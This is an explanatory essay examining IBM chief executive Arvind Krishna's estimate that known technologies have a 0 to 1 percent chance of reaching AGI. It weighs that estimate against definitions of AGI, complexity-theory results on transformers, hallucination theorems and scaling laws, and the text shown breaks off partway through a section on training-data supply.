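# Can Large Language Models Reach AGI Without New Ways of Integrating Knowledge? The Evidence and the Probability Estimates

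## The zero-to-one-percent estimate and what it covers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for a machine that would match people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Large language models (LLMs) took AGI from research papers into company strategy. These are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Researchers are divided, as are investors, over whether LLMs can lead to AGI or whether it needs some further invention. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, said on the podcast Decoder in late 2025 that the odds of known technologies reaching AGI were "0 to 1 percent", and that AGI would require fusing knowledge with LLMs.

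### What Krishna said

The Verge released the episode, *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna says there is no AI bubble after all*, on 1 December 2025, about a month after the conversation took place. In the transcript, *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans*, host Nilay Patel mentions OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company as that week's news and Apple's quarterly results as just out, which points to the last days of October. "Known technologies" therefore means those known in the autumn of 2025.

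Krishna gave the estimate after Patel asked whether business customers could justify the industry's spending if AGI never arrived. He first said that filling a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $80 billion, so the roughly 100 gigawatts that companies had announced in pursuit of AGI would cost $8 trillion, and the interest alone would take some $800 billion of profit. He then turned to what he called his "bigger gap", giving "really low odds", between 0 and 1 percent, that "the current set of known technologies" would lead to AGI. He also praised those technologies, which he expects to unlock trillions of dollars of productivity in companies.

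He said AGI "will require more technologies than the current LLM path", including a way to fuse knowledge with LLMs. He mentioned neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, but said he meant knowledge in a broader sense: "hard knowledge that people have spent thousands of years discovering". If somebody worked out how to fuse that knowledge with an LLM, his answer would become "maybe", but he said that even then he would not be at 100 percent.

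The figure is also not Krishna's probability that AGI will ever exist. Asked what might come after LLMs, he said he suspected there was a further technology and compared the present with 2016, when, he said, nobody could have predicted today's LLMs. He expects universities to find this technology and thinks it will be used alongside LLMs rather than replace them. The subheading "Zero-Chance AGI?" in the trade publication eeNews Europe's report obscures this distinction.

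He offered no calculation, no definition of AGI and no date. He did give dates in his forecast for quantum computers in the same interview. He put the odds of "something remarkable" in three and a half years at 20 or 30 percent, thought them far better at four years and called them "really high" at five. Taken literally, his AGI estimate covers all future time, which makes it a stronger claim than a forecast about the next decade would be.

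### The Davos remark and after

Krishna returned to the subject at the World Economic Forum in Davos, held on 19–23 January 2026 according to IBM's *Join us at the World Economic Forum*. NDTV's *Is India Behind US, China In AI?* reports that he compared belief in AGI to religion. He said some people think more training and scale will achieve AGI, but he disagreed: "We don't yet know how to truly infuse knowledge into models." He called this "the scientific gap". He also said the ten largest LLMs performed within a narrow band of one another, and took this as a sign that the next leap would not come from scale. That inference is weak as it stands, because ten models of similar size, built by similar methods, would perform alike whether or not a much larger one would do better.

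Krishna's later public remarks were mostly about costs and customers. At IBM's Think conference in May 2026, he rejected the idea of AI becoming autonomous in the sense of being conscious and described it as a powerful tool under human control, according to theCUBE Research's *Special Breaking Analysis*. In June he updated his data-centre calculation for Masters of Scale's *IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, again without giving odds on AGI. In November Krishna (2026) wrote about the price of running models in *IBM CEO*, a commentary for Fortune. In an NDTV interview that month, he forecast how much of the text that AI systems process will go through models anyone can download, as reported in EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens*. None of these remarks revised his estimate of 0 to 1 percent, and it is unknown whether he would give the same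 figure after the advances of 2026.

### His expertise and IBM's interests

Krishna knows the field better than most chief executives. He joined IBM in 1990 and ran its research division and its cloud business before becoming chief executive in April 2020, according to AIwire's *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on the Good, Bad, and Ugly of AI* (2025). He also saw IBM's Watson computer win the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 and then fail to repeat that success in health care, which he now calls an "inappropriate" choice. But his own record is in wireless systems, security software, cloud computing and research management, and he presented the AGI estimate as an opinion "from a geeky technical view", without any IBM result to support it.

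IBM has money at stake. Krishna told Masters of Scale that IBM is "not a foundation model provider", meaning that it does not compete to build the large general models that others build products on. He expects those models to become commodities within perhaps one to three years. IBM sells software that connects models to a company's data and controls what they may do with it, along with smaller models for particular trades, so it would benefit if LLMs were useful, interchangeable and incomplete. *IBM CEO Krishna* (Millward, 2026) reports that IBM already has more than $4 billion in annual recurring AI revenue. IBM also stands to lose if the model makers' products can do more than he expects. In February 2026 its shares fell 13 percent in their worst day since October 2000, after Anthropic announced that its Claude Code tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, the old language of IBM's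 mainframes (Vlastelica, 2026, *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*).

The laboratories that predict AGI also have commercial interests, and larger ones than IBM's, because investors value them partly on the prospect of AGI. IBM does not gain from talking AI down in general, and Krishna does not do so. A commercial interest is a good reason to examine an argument closely, but Krishna gave very little argument, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

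### How an LLM learns and how people use it

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "water boils at 100 degrees", a good model might give "Celsius" a probability of 90 percent and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. The model computes these probabilities in a long series of calculations that use billions or more numbers, called weights.

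Training sets the weights. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model predicts each token of an enormous collection of text from the tokens before it, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that in fact follows. The penalty for each token is

loss = −ln p(correct next token | the tokens before it)

The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, which researchers call the pretraining loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nearly all LLMs use a transformer, a network design from 2017 in which a fixed number of layers update each token's representation using information from other tokens.

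Nobody has to label the training data, because the text already contains the answers. Krishna regards this as the main advance over earlier neural networks, which he called "bespoke and fragile". People had to label examples for those networks one task at a time, and do it again when the task changed. He estimated the total gain in speed, tuning and ease of deployment at about a hundredfold.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is different from answering questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can do the scoring by checking whether an answer matches the correct one or whether code passes a test. Such training encourages models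 to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text that comes before the answer and gives the model more steps of computation.

A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, but the contents of its context window change. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, such as the question, the earlier conversation and any documents. Each time the model produces a token, the software appends it to this text, and the model then produces the next one. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, perhaps for a web search or a calculation, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context window. In retrieval, software finds relevant stored documents or records and adds them to the context window.

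A model can therefore draw a fact from its weights or from its context window. Training spreads a fact in the weights over many numbers, so there is no single entry to correct. Anyone can read and change a fact in the context window, but the model still has to use it properly and loses it once the text is gone. Neither amounts to continual learning, the lasting learning from new experience that people do every day.

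Krishna did not say which route his "hard knowledge" should take, or whether it needs another. In the Decoder interview he praised LLMs for taking in new data without starting over. In May 2025, according to AIwire, he argued that even a small model could ingest all of a company's data. At Davos he recommended small models infused with a country's own data, and at the same event he said that nobody yet knows how to infuse knowledge. So he must mean something more than further training on new documents, which he thinks already works. The best clue is that, shortly after giving the estimate, he called LLMs "statistical in nature" and asked, "where's the deterministic piece?" He seems to want knowledge that always gives the right answer, as a multiplication table does, instead of only making it very likely. This is an inference from a few spoken sentences.

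### Three readings of "current technology"

Krishna moved from "the current set of known technologies" to "the current LLM path" within a few sentences, though the two phrases cover different things. News reports varied the wording further. Fortune (2025) wrote of "our current technology", IT Jungle (2025) of the current set of AI technologies, and eeNews Europe of approaches centred on LLMs. The estimate has at least three possible interpretations.

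| Reading | What counts as current technology | What the estimate then denies |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A text predictor made larger, with more data and computing power | That scale alone is enough |
| Middle | The same model with reinforcement learning, tools and retrieval | That the leading laboratories' products, improved along present lines, will become AGI |
| Wide | Every AI method known in late 2025 | That any combination of existing methods will do |

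Each row contains the one above it. Anything a bare text predictor can achieve, a developer with more methods to hand can achieve as well, so the probabilities can only stay level or rise as the reading widens:

P(AGI by narrow means) ≤ P(AGI by middle means) ≤ P(AGI by wide means)

If the wide figure is at most 1 percent, the other two must be as well, but the reverse does not follow. Someone may be certain that larger text predictors will stall and still think it likely that reinforcement learning, memory and tools will make up the difference. In much of the public argument about Krishna's number, people cite evidence against the scaling-only view (the belief that more data, parameters and computing power are enough) as though it supported the wide claim.

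On the narrow reading, many people agree with Krishna, including most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Few commercially important opponents would dispute this reading, since the leading laboratories were already using reinforcement learning and tools heavily by the time he spoke. On the middle reading, he disagrees directly with those laboratories. On the wide reading, he expects everyone to fail, including the researchers building the kind of systems he seems to favour.

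Krishna's remark about knowledge makes the meaning of "current technology" more important. Google began using a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as entities joined by named relations, in its search results in 2012, and retrieval for language models had been a named technique since 2020. If "current technology" means a bare text predictor, these older inventions at least partly met Krishna's requirement before he stated it, and might already be the fusion he asks for. If it means every known method, his 0 to 1 percent estimate also covers retrieval and knowledge graphs, and he is saying that the existing ways of adding knowledge aren't enough and that AGI needs one nobody has yet.

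The wide reading, in which the estimate also covers hybrid systems, fits his words best. A hybrid system combines an LLM with a distinct component such as a database, a program interpreter or a proof checker. He attached the phrase "known technologies" to the number, and at Davos he said the method of infusing knowledge was still unknown. He is also very unlikely to have overlooked retrieval, since he heads a company that connects models to corporate data. But "the current LLM path" and his Davos complaint about "more training and scale" are narrower, and he may not have had hybrid systems in mind when he gave the figure.

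On every reading of the estimate, it is also unclear how different a technology must be to count as new, because Krishna's usage varies. When Patel asked how the Watson of 2011 related to today's LLMs, Krishna replied that "it's literally the same technologies", because both came out of neural networks and statistical learning. Later he listed machine learning, deep learning and LLMs as separate technologies, with a fourth still to come. By the first standard, almost anything that laboratories build out of neural networks in the next twenty years will count as current technology, which makes the estimate very bold. By the second, one good idea about memory might count as the missing invention, so a laboratory working on LLMs could reach AGI without proving him wrong.

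### Three definitions of AGI

Patel complained during the interview that no one can define AGI, although Microsoft and OpenAI had just announced an agreement with terms that expire when OpenAI declares that AGI has been achieved. Krishna did not define it either. Fortune's report uses the magazine's own definition, an AI that can "match or surpass human intelligence". Benjamin Larsen of the World Economic Forum gives the everyday definition, a system that can understand, learn and apply knowledge across a range of tasks comparable to a human's. Neither definition specifies what to test, but three more precise ones do, and they lead to different questions about LLMs and knowledge.

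*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of an educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper draws on the psychology of human intelligence and divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, vision, and storing long-term memories. Strength in one ability cannot make up for the lack of another. General knowledge counts for a tenth of the total, and LLMs were already strong in it in 2025, but GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories. By this definition, Krishna seems to be pointing to the wrong gap, unless his "knowledge" includes the ability to keep acquiring it.

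François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill at all. A developer can buy skill at almost any single task with enough practice data or enough built-in rules, he argues, so what counts is how efficiently a system acquires skills it did not have. In outline, each task contributes

skill × difficulty of generalisation ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

By Chollet's measure, if two programs play a new game equally well, the one that needed ten rounds of practice is more intelligent than the one that needed ten million. Krishna's remedy is for engineers to put hard knowledge into the model, but this measure counts that as prior knowledge. A model given the whole of chemistry ready-made would therefore earn less credit for solving chemistry problems. It would earn credit only if the knowledge helped it learn something else quickly. A sceptic who follows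 Chollet may agree with Krishna that scale is not enough and still think that building in more knowledge is the wrong remedy.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by results, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". How a system achieves this doesn't matter, so a fact stored in a database is as good as one stored in the weights. Of the three definitions, this one is the most favorable to hybrid systems. Under it, Krishna's distinction between LLMs and LLMs with fused knowledge matters only to the extent that it affects performance at that work.

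Whether AI meets the charter's standard depends heavily on how "most" and "work" are read, though. Krishna told Patel that 60 percent of American workers have frontline jobs, in places such as building sites and warehouses. If the charter's phrase counts jobs, software can't meet the standard without capable robots, whatever it knows. If it counts only work done at a computer, the standard is much lower. Krishna's near-term expectations still fall well short of it. He told Patel that AI might displace up to 10 percent of US jobs over the next couple of years. In May 2025 he had also told analysts, according to AIwire, that AI would not learn within ten years to read what motivates a particular person at a client company. That prediction is easier to check than the 0 to 1 percent estimate because it has a date and specifies a human ability.

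## What mathematical proofs say about the limits of transformers

A proof would be the best support for an estimate as low as Krishna's, because a theorem about transformers applies to every transformer anyone could build, at any size, whereas measurements cover only existing models. Sceptics often cite such theorems. Each one assumes something about how the model works or what it has to learn, and its relevance to AGI depends on those assumptions.

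### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A longer input gives each layer of a transformer more tokens to process at once, but it doesn't add layers. To work out how this limits transformers, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, compared them with circuits made of threshold gates, simple components that switch on when at least a set number of their inputs are on. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve if their depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, stays the same however long the input is, and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Such a circuit is like a huge crowd of clerks who all work at once and have the same number of rounds, say fifty, to finish a problem of any length.

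Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC0. They simulate each layer with a fixed-depth circuit of threshold gates, then stack these circuits. They assume that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows only with the logarithm of the input length, which is reasonable because 20 bits are enough to number a million positions. The proof holds for any weights, so training the model more or storing more facts in its weights can't remove the limit.

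TC0 is large enough to include adding up or multiplying together long lists of numbers, but it probably leaves out many problems whose steps have to follow one another. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of tracking where a ball ends up when five balls are rearranged by a list of instructions: swap balls 1 and 3, swap 3 and 5, swap 4 and 2, and so on. A person would carry out the swaps one at a time. Clerks working in parallel could finish sooner by merging neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then merging the results in pairs until one rearrangement was left. That takes about 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million, so the number of rounds still grows with the list, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

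Some problems of this type have a shortcut. Suppose each instruction either flips a light switch or leaves it alone. Counting the flips and checking whether the total is odd or even shows whether the light ends up on, and this takes a fixed number of rounds. Nobody has found a shortcut for five balls. In 1989 David Barrington proved that the five-ball problem is as hard as any in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. A fixed-depth shortcut for the balls would therefore give one for every problem in NC1. This is why *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses rearrangements as its test case for state tracking in general.

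Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it. As Merrill and colleagues point out, nobody has proved that even one problem solvable in polynomial time (in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length) lies outside TC0. The question was still open in August 2026, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). So although one-pass transformers have been proved to stay inside TC0, the claim that the five-ball problem lies outside it is a widely held conjecture.

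If the conjecture is right, the limit also applies to following chess moves in certain notations and to working out what a computer program does. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) extends the limit to video by proving that tracking five or more objects as they change places is at least as hard as the five-ball problem.

The limit concerns inputs of unlimited length, and a model with enough layers may never meet it in practice. Consider the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network, which also lies outside TC0 according to a common conjecture that *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) contains a proof that an idealised transformer with *d* layers can solve it for any network of up to

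2^((d − 20)/2) points

By this formula, 60 layers are enough for about a million points and 80 for about a billion. Doubling the number of points requires only two more layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the limit comes from parallel processing itself. Transformers are cheap to train at large scale because they process all the tokens of a text at once, and any equally parallel design will probably have a similar weakness. Merrill and colleagues confirmed this for two versions of the state-space model, a rival to the transformer that appears to process text in order. The recurrent network, an older design, does process text in order, and in their experiments it learned to track rearrangements with a single layer. So did a slightly modified state-space model. If one-pass state tracking were the only thing LLMs lacked to reach AGI, the missing technology would already have been known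 when Krishna spoke, though it is unclear whether such designs can match transformers at scale.

### What changes when the model writes out its steps

The TC0 theorem does not apply to models that read their own output, as LLMs do whenever they write a chain of thought. With the five balls, a model can write down the new order after each swap. It can then easily produce the next line in one pass, using only the last order and the next swap. The text serves as its memory, and the number of passes grows with the list of swaps.

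*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much this adds depends on how many steps the model may write for an input of *n* tokens. The last row of the table comes from other proofs in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

| Steps written before the answer | For 1,000 tokens | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
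| In proportion to log *n* | About 10 | Little or nothing more |
| In proportion to *n* | About 1,000 | The five-ball problem and any other task of tracking a fixed number of states |
| Any fixed power of *n* | 1,000,000 for *n*² | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

To prove the stronger results, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along a tape reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so it writes one token for each step of the machine, recording which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and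 retrieves the symbol it wrote.

The construction idealises the model a little by using a form of attention that picks out certain tokens and ignores all others, whereas real models blend information from many tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Jiang and colleagues proved the result in the last row of the table for blended attention in 2026, showing that transformers that use it can also imitate any Turing machine. The amount of computation is a more serious problem. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical, and *n*³ steps for a 1,000-token input would already mean generating a billion tokens.

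Real context windows also fill up. An external memory that the model can read and write removes that limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal credit Schuurmans (2023) with an earlier proof of this kind for a transformer with such a memory. If the memory can grow without limit, the system is universal, meaning it can run any computation that any computer can. This is a modest result, because even the simplest programming languages are universal. But it removes one argument for Krishna's figure, because if intelligence is a computation, an LLM with a chain of thought and such a memory can in principle run it.

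### Why a possible solution may be hard to learn

All these theorems are about what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights. Training has to find that setting from a limited number of examples, and it may instead produce a rule that works on those examples but fails on others.

Far fewer theorems deal with what transformers learn in training than with what they can represent. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies the problem of telling whether two points in a network are connected, and leaves out chain of thought to isolate what the basic design learns. It shows that a transformer can learn a genuine algorithm for the problem, but only from the right training data. That is encouraging for developers who can choose their data, but it covers one well-defined problem and gives no guarantee for a model that learns from whatever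 people have written. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the relation between such formal results and the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field. Researchers have measured many failures on long puzzles that a chain of thought could in principle solve, and the theorems about what transformers can represent don't explain them.

### The claim that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

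One much-discussed theorem is far broader, covering every learning method, present or future. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a proof that building human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time or data required grows too quickly with the complexity of the situations for any real project to supply it. They conclude that AGI is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades and call existing systems "decoys".

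Their proof features an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data: as many samples as she likes of situations and what people did in them, without errors or bias. She may use any method she likes. She has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, that meets a very low standard:

P(the program responds as a person might) ≥ chance + a small margin

The margin may even shrink as situations become more complex, as long as it does not shrink too fast. Ingenia will still fail, they argue, because of a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The puzzle consists of samples that each pair a string of bits with a yes-or-no label. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than chance, and the solver has to say which. If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, one could feed it the samples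 and test the resulting program on fresh ones. The program would beat chance exactly when a perfect predictor existed, so the test would solve the puzzle efficiently. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method exists. As with TC0, the conclusion relies on a standard conjecture, in this case that a large family of problems called NP-hard has no efficient solutions.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the puzzle's samples, which can come from any source that a computer can efficiently imitate. Some of those sources are designed to be unlearnable, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, since people's chess moves follow the rules of chess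 and their sentences mostly follow grammar. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out tasks that neural networks can learn. If one replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, every step still holds, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

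A possible repair to the proof is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy replies that people do long calculations with pen and paper, and that data including the intermediate steps might be much easier to learn from. Nobody has proved that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to. But his objection is correct, so the theorem is not evidence against any particular way of building AGI.

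If the theorem did hold for human behaviour, Krishna's remedy would fail along with every other approach. Van Rooij and colleagues allow Ingenia any means of producing her program, and an LLM with a database and a proof checker attached is another program she might find. They also argue explicitly that building the abilities one at a time and joining them together would be intractable. Engineers could build in knowledge about people or the world so that the machine wouldn't have to learn it from samples, but this would help only because human behaviour is not an arbitrary source of data. Guerzhoy makes this point, and it applies equally to an LLM whose design happens to suit human language.

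Children are a harder case for the theorem, because its proof assumes that human thought is a form of computation, and a child comes to behave like a human after a few years of limited and messy experience. If no efficient method can do this, children can't do it either. A defender could answer that children inherit a great deal of structure that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find. This is plausible, but it implies that a learner with a suitable starting point can succeed. Engineers would then have to find such a starting point, and the theorem doesn't show how hard that is.

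### Why a text predictor must sometimes be wrong

A theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) is the closest thing to a mathematical version of Krishna's complaint that LLMs are statistical. Hallucinating here means producing a plausible falsehood. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

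It builds on an old method of estimating how much one has not yet seen. If a birdwatcher has made 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20 percent. The same applies to facts in a training text. If 20 percent of them appear exactly once, about 20 percent of the facts in further text of the same kind will be new. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match real frequencies, has to reserve about that much probability for statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of those are true, and almost all the candidates are false, so most of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. This happens even if the training text contains no errors:

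hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a more general version. Any language model can double as a judge of statements, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The errors of the judge then set a minimum for the errors of the writer:

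error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

The middle term is tiny because a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers. Pretraining also keeps the last term small, because a model that could still lower its loss by making a whole group of statements more or less probable has not finished training. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

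Because the proofs don't assume a transformer, a completely new design would face the same limit if its developers trained it to match the distribution of text. But the theorem doesn't imply that a model will get Einstein's birthday wrong, since it appears in many places, or arithmetic, since it follows rules.

The error is also easy to avoid. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a list of questions and answers, which answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, because it isn't built to match the distribution of text. Training after pretraining can move an LLM toward this behavior, and they think it has not gone further because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a blind guess at a birthday, worth 1/365 of a point on average,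 scores better than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for that answer.

They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. For a confidence target *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90 percent a mistake costs 9 points, so a model that is 80 percent sure expects to lose a point by answering and does better to abstain.

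Lookup helps in a different way, because a model can find a rare fact in a database without having learned it. Kalai and Vempala note that this can work even if the database contains nothing beyond the training text. But when a search finds nothing, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess. Lookup also doesn't prevent reasoning errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. A database would hardly have helped, but DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes a chain of thought, spelled the word out and got the right answer, 1.

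These theorems support Krishna's description of LLMs better than his forecast. They explain why a purely statistical model is unreliable about rare facts, such as strangers' birthdays. But educated adults don't know those facts either and usually say so, and in 2025 there were already known methods for having a model decline to answer or look a fact up.

### From a theorem to a probability

To get from any of these results to a probability of AGI, one has to add a premise about what AGI requires. Suppose that a theorem rules out some ability for a certain design. The design can reach AGI only if one of the theorem's assumptions is false or AGI doesn't need the ability. Therefore

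P(AGI by this design) ≤ P(an assumption is false) + P(AGI doesn't need the ability)

An estimate of 1 percent would require both terms on the right to be very small. For the five balls, the first term is small if the model answers in one pass, because few experts doubt the conjecture about TC0. The second term is large, since people can't follow a million swaps in their heads either. If the model may write out its steps, the theorem doesn't apply. For the theorem about Dr Ingenia, the first term isn't small, because human behaviour is not arbitrary data. The hallucination theorems apply to models that have only been pretrained, and even for those it is doubtful that AGI requires knowing facts that appeared once in a trillion words.

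The positive theorems don't raise the probability of AGI by much, because a suitable set of weights may exist without any practical way to find it.

Some arguments against LLMs reach a stronger conclusion without a theorem. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) argues that current neural networks can't become AGI at any scale because they lack the structure that genuine understanding requires. If this were right, it would be enough to justify a probability estimate near zero. But the argument depends on Bui's account of understanding, which a reader can reject without having to refute a proof.

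On the middle reading of Krishna's estimate, a proof would have to cover models that write out their steps, use tools and learn from the data people actually produce. None of these theorems covers such models, so an estimate of 1 percent has to rest mainly on evidence about how real models improve and where they fail.

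## How far performance follows from more data and computing power

Before training a large LLM, developers can use its size and the amount of training text to forecast very well how accurately it will predict text. The scaling-only view depends on this relationship. It also assumes that better prediction will keep bringing new abilities until none are missing, and that developers won't run out of text or computing power first.

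### The Chinchilla scaling law

The best-known version of the forecast comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training text, because no one can be certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited training text. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

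"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its advice on how to divide a training budget with a model called Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and to two larger models.

| | Chinchilla | 10 times the parameters and text | 100 times the parameters and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss, E | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
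| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.045 |
| Total, L | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.75 |

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so each column requires a hundred times as much computing power as the one before. Each hundredfold increase halves the avoidable loss. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct token (the geometric mean, e^−L) rises from 14.4 percent to 16.3 and then 17.3 percent, but cannot exceed 18.5 percent. If intelligence is proportional to this probability, further scaling can add little.

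The constants are reported more precisely than they are known. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data from a published chart, refitted the formula and estimated E at about 1.82. Their constants give a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the model ten times larger. The original constants give the larger model a loss of 1.81, which is below the new E, so no model could reach it under the new fit, whatever its size. Both fits show diminishing returns but imply different amounts of remaining improvement, and neither included a model anywhere near the size of today's largest.

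### Why a smooth fall in loss doesn't reveal which abilities will appear

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the model's computing power. Predicting what the model would be able to do was much harder.

Some of the difficulty comes from how people score tasks. Suppose a calculation takes 50 steps and one wrong step spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish correctly about once in 200 attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds in 61 percent of attempts, and at 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds in 95 percent. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a sudden new ability. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave partial credit for nearly correct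 arithmetic, and many of the sudden jumps that other researchers had reported became gradual.

Performance is still hard to forecast with partial credit, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Most tokens are easy or unimportant, and the few that determine whether a proof or a program is correct barely affect the average. A developer who knows that the loss will fall by 0.1 doesn't know which tokens the model will predict better.

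Loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyzes when the model with the lower loss is the less accurate one. On questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 70 percent of the time and gives its choice a probability of 70 percent has a loss of 0.61. A model that is right 80 percent of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99 percent has a loss of 0.93, because each mistake made with such high confidence adds a lot to the loss.

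Over the history of LLMs, lower loss has gone with greater ability, but people could match particular abilities to particular losses only after the fact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark on OpenAI's loss chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would fall where. This uncertainty weakens a confident forecast of AGI from scaling. It also weakens Krishna's skeptical forecast, since the drop in loss from 1.81 to 1.75 might bring very little or might bring the abilities he thinks are missing.

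### The supply of text and the case that pretraining was slowing

The formula assumes that a developer can always find more text. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that public text written by people totals about 300 trillion tokens after allowing for quality and repetition, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

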